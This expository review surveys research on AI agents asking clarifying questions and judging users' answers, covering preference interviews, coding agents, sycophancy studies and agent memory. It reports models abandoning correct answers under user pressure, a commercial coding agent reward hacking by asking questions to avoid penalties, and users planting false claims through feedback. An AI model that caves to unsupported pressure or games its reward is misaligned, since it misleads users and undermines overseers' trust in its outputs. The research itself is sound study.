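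Li and colleagues tested three styles of question and assigned each participant to one. Some participants got open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. Others got yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like reading about health and wellness. The rest judged examples generated by GPT-4, such as the headline and summary of an imaginary article about yoga and mental health.

The interviews covered which online articles a person would want to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. People disagree about all of these, so GPT-4 could not do well just by giving the most common answer. The 388 participants were split into groups of 19 to 31. For comparison, some had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that. In the article task, other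 comparison groups labelled real news articles.

A good method should take little effort and lead to accurate predictions. Li and colleagues express this as minimising

α · C + β · A

where C is the cost to the person, A measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's own decisions, and α and β set how much each matters. Giving everybody the same five minutes holds the time part of C roughly constant, so that the groups can be compared on A.

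GPT-4 predicted people's judgements better after an interview than with no information about them. The improvement was statistically significant in the article and bread tasks, but in the email task it was significant only for the made-up examples. Interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs in every task, though the difference in the bread task could have been due to chance. The gains were smaller and less certain on a stricter measure, which ignored exact probabilities and checked only whether GPT-4 ranked the cases people accepted above the ones they rejected.

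Participants rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and labelling examples or answering yes-or-no questions was generally easier.

The paragraphs participants wrote did worst in the email task, where GPT-4 was slightly less accurate with them than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average on a scale of 1 to 7, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. An agent that relies on what users volunteer will miss what they leave out, and users won't tell it that something is missing.

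An interviewer might also change the preferences it asks about. Li and colleagues compared how people judged the test cases after an interview and after writing alone, and saw no shift. This result is reassuring about five minutes of neutral questions, but it is weak evidence about months of conversation with an agent that has something to gain. The participants were also paid English speakers in the United States, and they judged articles without having to read them.

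### Choosing the next question by calculation

In GATE, GPT-4 has to estimate which question would be most informative. OPEN, a system by Handa and colleagues, uses a statistical model for this instead. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model keeps a large set of guesses about how much this reader cares about each feature, and the guesses vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked highly. Each question compares two options, and each option combines two of the ten features, which allows 990 comparisons. The system searches all of them and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turns that comparison into an ordinary question with a sample article for each option.

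As a made-up example of one round, suppose the system has only two guesses about a reader's preferences and assigns them equal probability. In the first, science is worth 3 to the reader and politics 1. In the second, those values are swapped. Sport is worth 0 in both. The system uses the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choice, with the reader's reliability set to 1.

| Question | Picks science if the first guess is right | Picks science if the second guess is right | Expected information gain |
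|---|---|---|---|
| Science or politics? | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Science or sport? | 95% | 73% | 0.07 bits |

The reader would probably choose science over sport in either case, so the system asks about science and politics. If the reader picks science, the probability of the first guess rises from 50% to 88%. The expected weight on science rises from 2 to 2.76, and the weight on politics falls from 2 to 1.24. The system would now predict a 79% chance that the reader picks science over politics in a new pair of articles, up from 50%. The next round starts from these updated weights.

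Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people recruited online, with about 40 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of any method that relied on GPT-4 alone. Given the answers to OPEN's questions, GPT-4 made worse predictions than the statistical model did. So a language model's weakness as an interviewer lies partly in how it uses the answers. One participant complained that the chatbot asking open questions repeated the same question in the same way, and another that it ignored much of what they wrote.

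Still, when GPT-4 made the predictions, they were far better after its own open questions than after either-or questions, presumably because people could mention things nobody had thought to ask about. OPEN can't use such answers because it can only process choices between its ten features. If GPT-4's list of features leaves out something that matters to a reader, OPEN won't find it, however many rounds of questions it asks.

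People's own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN learned. Asking people what matters most is therefore a poor substitute for watching them choose, at least for news articles, the only subject Handa and colleagues tested.

### Training a model to ask

GPT-4 asked questions in these studies because it was instructed to. Without such instructions, chat models tend to guess what a request means and answer it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this habit comes from how companies collect preference pairs. An annotator compares two possible next messages, and a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question whose benefit would only appear later in the conversation. The remedy is to judge the question only after the conversation has continued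 long enough to show whether it helped.

Two methods from 2024 did this with small models that are now well out of date. In Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues' *STaR-GATE* (2024), a model received an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and could put up to three questions to a role-player. The role-player was another language model with a short written biography. GPT-4, which could see the biography, wrote an ideal answer for that person. From ten simulated conversations about each request, Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation s that maximised

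log p(g | t, s)

which is the log of the probability that the original model gives to the ideal answer g after reading the request t and the conversation. They then trained the model to ask the questions in the conversations they had kept.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the new model's final answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. When the original model wrote the answers using the replies to the trained model's questions, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% a round later. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from learning to use the role-player's replies rather than from asking better questions. An early version, trained only on questions, lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by adding the model's own answers to the training examples.

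Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions that annotators had interpreted differently. A question about "football", for example, can refer to different sports. For each interpretation, a simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question. The researchers scored the clarifying question by how many of these users then got the answer they expected. If a direct answer scored equally well, the researchers preferred it because it saved the user a turn.

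When Llama 3, an open model from Meta, answered directly, it scored 24.8 out of 100 on F1, which here measures how well the model's answers match the set that users expected. Asking clarifying questions chosen by an ordinary reward model raised the score to 30.9, and choosing questions by the results they later led to raised it to 36.5. The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. An older Llama model that could either ask or answer agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

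Oddly, asking also raised Llama 3's score on questions that people had marked as unambiguous, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general. But their simulated users had access to the answer they were expected to want, while a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer outright, but less obvious hints could have remained.

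### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, went beyond one question and one reply. For a user with goal g, they score a message m by

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + what follows | g)]

where E is the average over several simulated continuations. R adds up how well the task turned out and how engaging another language model found the conversation, then subtracts a penalty for length. A reply that guesses at the user's meaning can look good at first and still score badly once the simulated user has to correct it. In principle R covers the whole conversation, but looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit at an acceptable cost.

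Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. In simulation it beat the same model prompted to ask questions, though its code passed its tests only 13% of the time, up from 11%. They then tested the coding-trained version on questions about passages of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. It also asked on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, so a good part of what it learned was to ask more often.

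Wu and colleagues also tested their trained model on people, which most work on training models to ask questions does not do. They recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The workers didn't know which they had. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original.

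The version that was only instructed to ask questions was the slowest of the three, and one worker complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Asking therefore saved people time only when the model had learned to do it well. One worker criticised the original model for agreeing with almost everything. The trained model also drew complaints, including one from a worker who had to repeat information they had already given.

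This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce an assistant that real people like. But every worker had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study can't show whether users would tolerate questions if they were free to leave after the first reply. The workers also judged their own documents, and an engaging conversation may have made those documents seem better to them.

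Rewarding outcomes also makes reward hacking possible. For example, a commercial coding agent began asking questions to avoid penalties.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Questions matter more in long tasks, because an agent may take dozens of steps based on a wrong guess before the user sees anything. Programming is a convenient place to study this, since automatic tests can check whether the agent solved the problem. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 real reports of problems in open-source software that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o then rewrote each report, removing most of the detail. The agent could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which had the full report and replied that it didn't have the information when the report contained no answer.

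Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and shortened reports to see how often they noticed that something was missing. The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking. The table shows the results when agents were told that they could ask if anything was unclear (neutral) and when they were told that asking was critical to success (strong). A miss is a shortened report on which the agent asked nothing, and a needless question is a question about a full report.

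| Model | Misses, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Misses, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the instruction was stronger. Llama 3.1 started asking about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best open coding models of its time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates probably don't hold for current agents, but the differences between the models show that a model can be good at programming without being good at noticing missing information.

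A miss in this table may mean that the agent noticed the gap but went ahead on an assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that research a question and write a long answer. It sorts their responses to incomplete requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of having noticed the gap. Stating an assumption can be better than asking when a mistake is easy to correct.

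In a separate test, the agents had to ask questions, and they solved significantly more of the shortened tasks than without asking, by as much as 74% for one model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The true benefit for a capable agent could be larger or smaller. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from what it already knew, possibly because the reports and their solutions were in its training data, which makes questions look less useful. But incomplete reports from real users usually keep more error messages and code than GPT-4o left in, so agents may have less missing information to ask about.

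The effort required of users depended on how the agent asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 got roughly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder got from about six. The Claude Sonnet models read the code before asking, so they asked only for what they couldn't find themselves. Qwen and DeepSeek asked straight away, and some of their questions were about things that were in the code. Asking questions did not save the agents work. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average with questions and 65 without.

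Users must also be able to answer the agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions whose answers appeared in the full report with questions whose answers did not. Users could plausibly describe behaviour they had observed, such as what an error message contained, but were unlikely to know the internal state of a cache. Details of the error also seemed to help the agent most, although the results were too uncertain to firmly rank what to ask about.

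Removing information lowered the coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained a small separate model to write questions, rewarding it for asking about information that tended to matter and that a user could supply. The agent solved 36.8% of tasks with this model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked only 3.0 questions per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

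The 23.7% comes from a slightly different selection of tasks, but if it applies here too, the questions added about 13 percentage points. A user would then have to answer about 23 of the small model's questions for each extra task solved, or about 39 of GPT-5's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user values a solved task and how long each answer takes. The small model asked all its questions before the coding agent began work, so its results don't show when an agent should interrupt the user during a long task.

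### Where simulated users differ from people

Li and colleagues tested whether simulated people could replace their participants. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions to act out, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, or a follower of Kant's ethics for the question about stealing bread. The methods of asking that worked well on simulated people generally worked well on real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread question. Someone who runs marathons may well like articles about running, but a person's moral judgements probably don't follow from a one-line statement of a theory.

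Simulated users can also provide information that real users often don't have. The one in *Ambig-SWE* could tell the agent which files needed changing, which many people who report a bug wouldn't know. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of tasks when it obtained file locations and 5% when it did not. Because the model chose when to ask for them, the answers may not account for the whole difference, but the weaker agents do seem to have relied on this information.

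A trained model can also adapt to one particular simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues replaced the role-player from training with two other language models, the win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one and peaked at 62% with the other, and real users differ from one another far more than these three models do.

Simulated users may differ from real ones most in patience. A simulated user replies to the sixth question as readily as to the first, while people on a social network often ignored questions that were hard to answer. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. The coding experiments therefore measure how much an agent gains if somebody supplies the missing information, but not how often a busy developer would supply it or how many questions would lead the developer to switch the agent off.

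## How accurate people's answers are, and how well models judge them

Real people are less dependable than most of these simulated users. Their answers about themselves can depend on how someone asks, and their claims about the world can be wrong. An agent that learns from replies has to allow for both problems. Recent experiments suggest that language models judge what users tell them well in some cases and poorly in others.

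### Preferences that form during the question

Asking people what they want usually assumes that they knew before the question came. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed nearly three decades of experiments that undermine this assumption. In one, people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino considered pairs of bets like this one, played with chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
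- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the risky one. An agent would therefore reach opposite conclusions about most of these people depending on whether it asked "Which do you prefer?" or "What is each worth to you?"

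Economists who doubted the result tried stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which a conversation with a chatbot doesn't provide.

Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer directs attention to part of the question. People naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. With non-monetary prizes, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. When people choose between options, they tend to favour the one that is better on the most important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and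 filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

This complicates Handa and colleagues' finding that OPEN predicted people's article choices better than their own rankings did. The test used either-or choices, as OPEN's questions do, so it favoured OPEN. OPEN may overstate how much readers care about the most prominent feature.

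Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has made charts for years probably knows whether they like bar charts. In harder cases, people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding, according to Simon's (2008) summary of the research. An agent that helps someone choose a medical treatment may therefore be helping them form a preference rather than discovering one they already had. Slovic cites a philosopher who made the same point about doctors and concluded that they should take part in this process consciously, without dominating the patient.

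### What people say they do

People may tell a computer things that they keep from other people. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a possible example from a test of a tool that uses Anthropic's model Claude to interview people about their use of AI. A fact-checker told Claude about staying silent when a colleague said they hated AI, and added, "I don't tell anyone my process". But Anthropic used no human interviewers for comparison, so the test can't show that people were franker with a machine. The participants had also agreed to let Anthropic publish their transcripts, which may have made some of them more guarded.

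Candid answers can still be inaccurate. Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals (1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers) for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic then compared the interviews with its logs of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working on tasks with them) and 35% as automation (doing tasks for them). In the logs, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

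People may have described themselves as more hands-on than they are, but Anthropic gives several other possible reasons for the gap. The participants came from platforms for paid online tasks (though all had another main job), so they may not resemble Claude's users. They may also use other companies' systems for some of their work. After a conversation that looks like automation, they may edit the output themselves, which the logs don't record.

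The interviews also count people, while the logs count tasks. If seven people each have one collaborative conversation a week and three people each hand over ten tasks, then 70% of the people mainly collaborate but 81% of the conversations are automation, even though everyone has told the truth. The logs also change over time. Anthropic found that augmentation had overtaken automation again by November 2025, at 52% to 45%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Using those figures, the gap in augmentation between interviews and logs shrinks from 18 points to 13. The gap therefore does not measure how badly people report on themselves.

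Interviews and logs also each contain information that the other lacks. All 125 creative workers told Claude that they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Logs alone might suggest that this artist is happy to let the AI supply the ideas, but in the interview the artist said they wanted to stay in control.

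### When a user disputes an answer

A user may know more or less than the model about facts of the world, and the model has to judge which. Early chatbots did this badly. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46% of their answers on average. But that figure includes both mistakes the models corrected and right answers they abandoned.

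*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. In a further test, the same note began with "I think" to make it look like the user's own claim. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

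| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user makes the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers to users who had no evidence more readily than they accepted documented corrections. All four models also learned 7 to 15 percentage points less from the same evidence when it seemed to come from the user.

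The largest current models differ from one another just as widely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four of them factual questions, each with a proposed answer. The proposed answer was wrong for half the questions, which the model had previously answered correctly, and right for the other half, which it had answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 is much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many correct answers.

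Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were treating a user's false claim as information and giving it too much weight. They were testing the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that training on people's judgements teaches models to seek approval. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and never the user, the false claim had about the same effect as it did without that instruction. If they are right, an agent could believe too much of what users say even if it had no interest in pleasing anyone.

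Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how eleven leading models change their answers. They replayed the same conversations with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. On 240 moral questions, some models changed their answers more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, and others when the user only questioned the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion than with no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Testing a model with only one kind of pushback may therefore miss its sensitivity to the other.

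Arithmetic problems showed whether the changes were improvements. Under most of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% without pushback, and most of the recalculated answers were right. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript, it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

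### Why both rates are needed

A model that never changed its answer would never learn a fact from a user, yet it would score perfectly on a test that counted only abandoned right answers. If it always changed its answer, it would end up with whatever the last user said. Sinha (2026) tested several assistants in *SycoBench-600* and found that willingness to update does not by itself make a model selective about when to update.

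Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula that combines the two rates. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it gives up. If users challenge every answer without giving a reason, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · c − a · k

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 66% of multiple-choice questions right at first. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones. For every 1,000 questions, it fixed about 147 answers and lost about 90, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Challenges raise accuracy only when a model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. For Qwen3-4B, that threshold is 76%. With the same two rates, a model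 that was right 80% of the time would lose about 2 points. A model that was right 95% of the time would gain only if c were more than 19 times k, because the required ratio of c to k rises with initial accuracy.

Lee's test challenges right and wrong answers equally often, but people object more often to wrong answers. Suppose users object to 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, as in the Bayes calculation in the theory section. The model that was right 80% of the time would then gain 5.6 points instead of losing 2, if the answers users object to are as easy to change as the rest. Tests that challenge every answer don't measure this effect.

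The length of the reply also made a large difference. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens (a few sentences), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. The model needed space to work through the problem again. A lack of space might explain why *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones, though the results could also differ for other reasons. Lee tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

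Attempts to make models hold to their answers have often made them worse at learning from what they are told. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of claims to verify, the model gave up right answers 33 points less often, but it also accepted evidence for the right answer 54 points less often. Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities did not improve together. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models to resist users' mistaken claims, the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

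It is unclear whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Shapira and colleagues found that the same parts of a model's weights support both behaviours. But Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, weakened a model's deference to sources with much less effect on its agreement with users, and vice versa. If the two can be separated this way, developers may be able to make a model more sceptical of users' unsupported claims without making it ignore good sources. Ma and colleagues tried to separate yielding to pressure from accepting evidence, and got modest gains that varied by model.

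### Tone, expertise and argument

A confident tone or a claim to expertise can change a model's answer, but it does little to help the model distinguish true claims from false ones. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual and assertive rebuttals changed the model's answer 84.5% of the time, towards wrong answers as well as right ones. Huang and Zhang tested three strengths of opinion and three of challenge, and found that the effect did not rise steadily with confidence.

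*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when a user claimed authority, whether the model's first answer was right or wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step first protected right answers more than wrong ones, which is what an agent needs. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that simple rebuttals led models to correct wrong answers most often, while rebuttals with citations led them to abandon right answers most often.

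A wrong answer is also more persuasive when it comes with a plausible argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test on probability problems in which the user proposed a wrong answer. A wrong number alone lowered performance by 11% relative to no suggestion, while one supported by an argument from another model's real mistake lowered it by 34%. Users can give models such arguments when they paste in wrong answers from other chatbots.

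These effects matter less if users are usually right. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student mentioned an answer while asking for help. The model most affected, GPT-4.1 nano, became 14.7 points more accurate when the student was right and 15 points less accurate when the student was wrong. A tutor like this would mainly help students who already had the right answer, while confirming other students' mistakes.

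*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models in the same family give in less under repeated pressure. Models trained to reason also give in less. Size and recency alone are still poor guides, since Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and generation.

### Checking claims before using them

An agent can wait until after a conversation to decide whether a user is right. Liu and Mazumder (2020), in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, proposed that a chatbot keep what it learns from users in a separate store until other users confirm it. If someone says that London is in the UK, the chatbot saves the claim as unverified and asks other users about it at suitable moments. Once K different users, chosen at random, have confirmed the claim, the chatbot moves it to the knowledge it uses with everyone. Mazumder and Liu (2022) later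 developed their work on such systems into a book, *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*.

There is some evidence that facts from users are useful. In *Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues* (2019), a system that couldn't answer a question asked the user for related facts and worked out an answer from them. Liu and Mazumder report that its first-choice answers were right more often when it could collect three facts about each unfamiliar thing instead of one, an improvement of 14.4%. But they did not test the confirmation rule. The rule counts confirmations but doesn't cover disagreement, so it needs to count refusals as well. If one user in ten holds a common misconception and the chatbot keeps asking, it will collect three confirmations after about 30 people on average, 27 of whom will have said no.

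Choosing the people at random prevents members of an organised group from volunteering to confirm one another's claims. Liu and Mazumder warn that some users may mislead a chatbot on purpose, and later research found that a few users can plant false claims in a model through their feedback. Filtering out trolls can reduce this risk, but it doesn't catch sincere mistakes.

Asking other people takes time and tries their patience, so a developer may prefer to ask other AI models. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when a model's AI peers all agreed, their wrong answers harmed it more than their right answers helped. Asking the model to reason or reflect first did not reliably fix this. Several models may also share a mistake because they learned from similar text.

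For general facts, the agent can look the claim up, but it has to do so itself. Shapira and colleagues found that most models were influenced nearly as much by a user saying that a lookup tool had returned an answer as by the tool's actual result. Even a real lookup can give false assurance. In Kumar's experiments, a single note attributed to a verified source overturned between 45% and 88% of right answers in seven of eight models, and more authoritative wording had more effect. Anyone can label a note "verified", so a system should check where the note came from and whether it supports the claim.

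Recording who made a claim is useful if the model uses that information, and some evidence suggests it would. When Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right on earlier questions, the models followed sources with better records more often. The agent could also record how sure the user was, but a person's past accuracy is probably a safer guide than their confidence, given how poorly models respond to tone.

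The right check also depends on what kind of statement it is. Liu and Mazumder's chatbot would learn a user's likes and dislikes for a profile of that user, while facts about the world would go into a shared knowledge base. For the charting agent, the difference might look like this:

| What the user says | Where it applies | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|
| "I like bar charts" | This user | The user's later choices |
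| "These figures are in thousands of euros" | This file | The file's notes, or a colleague |
| "Switzerland uses the euro" | Everywhere | A reference work, which would show that it's false |

Asking other users to confirm the first statement would be pointless, because their tastes have no bearing on it. The second is a fact, but strangers can't confirm it, so a rule that requires K random users to confirm a statement would leave it unverified. The agent should add only the third to the knowledge it shares with everyone, and only if it passes the check.

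### When a statement goes into memory

A mistake that an agent stores can affect many later answers, when the user may no longer be thinking about it. The risk of error grows with the number of stored statements an answer relies on. If 5% of stored statements are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer that relies on ten statements has about a 40% chance of including at least one that is wrong.

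Storage can also make a weak claim look stronger. A user says, "I think the Leeds office has closed," and the agent saves "The Leeds office has closed." The saved version omits the user's doubt and the fact that only one person said it, so the agent may treat it as established the next time it reads it. Sonnet 5 adopted answers from a trusted source more readily than answers from a user, which suggests that a claim could gain weight when its origin is lost. Keeping the speaker, date and original wording with each memory would help prevent this.

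The agent may also draw conclusions from what it has stored. If it accepts that the Leeds office has closed, it might move the office's clients to York in another record and then book a meeting there. Deleting the original statement would not correct the client record or cancel the meeting. Liu and Mazumder argue that a chatbot needs to detect contradictions in what it knows and, when it finds an error, revise everything it inferred from that error. They describe both tasks as difficult. To make these revisions, the agent would have to record which statements each conclusion depends on, which is hard when a language model draws on many memories at once.

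Repeating a stored claim can also spoil later checks. If the agent tells other users that the Leeds office has closed and then asks them to confirm it, some will repeat what it told them, and their answers would look like independent confirmation. The agent should therefore seek confirmation before it uses a claim with others, and ask "Which offices are open?" rather than "Has Leeds closed?", so that the question doesn't suggest the answer.

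Memories of preferences need similar care, because a person may have formed the preference while answering. "Chose the cheaper flight when offered two" is a more accurate memory than "Prefers cheap flights", since the user might have valued extra legroom highly if the agent had asked about that instead. If the agent stores the question with the answer, it can recognise when a new decision is different enough to ask again.

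## A field experiment with 236,000 questions on a social network

In most of the experiments so far, a language model or a participant who had agreed to take part always answered the agent's questions. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested an agent on people who had no particular reason to answer. Over eight months, it posted about 236,000 questions, such as "What kind of bird is this?", under strangers' photos on Instagram. About 30% got a usable answer.

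The agent was meant to improve a vision model, a program that gives short answers to questions about photos. Nobody rated the agent's questions. The system counted a question as a success if a reply contained an answer, and as a failure if the reply contained no answer or nobody replied. It trained the vision model on the answers it received.

### People who don't answer everything

Researchers who use active learning usually assume an oracle, a source that answers every question. This is reasonable for paid annotators. Under this assumption, the best question is the one the model is least sure about, however tedious it is to answer. But people on a social network scroll past tedious questions, and the vision model learns nothing from a question that goes unanswered. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people dislike supplying label after label.

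The agent therefore had to learn which questions people would answer while it learned about photos. Ordinary reinforcement learning was too slow for this. Krishna and colleagues estimated that it would need hundreds of millions of exchanges to find good questions among all possible sentences, and people would give up on the agent long before that.

### How the agent chose a question

At each step, the agent's state consisted of a new, randomly chosen photo and the answer to its previous question, which was blank if nobody had answered. Its action was to ask a question about the new photo. For learning, the state also included every earlier exchange and the current vision model, because a question that was useful in the first month might no longer improve the model by the sixth.

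Before the experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress realistic questions into short lists of numbers and turn those lists back into sentences. The agent learned only which list to choose for each photo, which made the search more manageable than building questions word by word. The part of the network that turned lists into sentences stayed fixed, so the agent couldn't start producing nonsense as it learned what people liked.

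After the agent posted a question, a parser read any reply and extracted the answer. Krishna's lecture slides, *The challenge with interacting with models*, describe it as a small language model trained on 50,000 replies annotated by crowdworkers. When the parser reported an answer, there was one 73% of the time, and the parser found 67% of the answers that existed. False reports raise the measured response rate and missed answers lower it, so the errors partly cancel out. If the same error rates held throughout the experiment, a measured response rate of 33% would mean a true rate of about 36%.

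The reward for a question had two parts:

R = α · R(interaction) + (1 − α) · R(knowledge)

R(interaction) came from a classifier that predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely people were to answer a given question about a given photo. The classifier learned from the agent's past successes and failures, so it served as a reward model without any ratings. R(knowledge) was the vision model's uncertainty about the answer. The number α, between 0 and 1, set the weight of each part.

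Krishna's slides use a photo of an elephant with a rhinoceros in front of it. The table adds made-up values to show how the reward would rank three questions about that photo.

| Question | Predicted chance of an answer | Model's uncertainty | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the grass? | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
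| What is in front of the elephant? | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Which hand is the person behind the guide holding up? | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

When α is 0, the reward is the same as in pure active learning, and the agent asks a question about the hand that almost nobody will answer. When α is 1, it asks about the grass, which the model can already identify as green, and when α is 0.5, it asks about the rhinoceros.

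But at 0.2 it still asks about the hand. The formula adds the two parts, so high uncertainty can make up for a tiny chance of an answer, and the designers have to choose α well. Multiplying the parts instead would favour the rhinoceros question, with no weight to choose.

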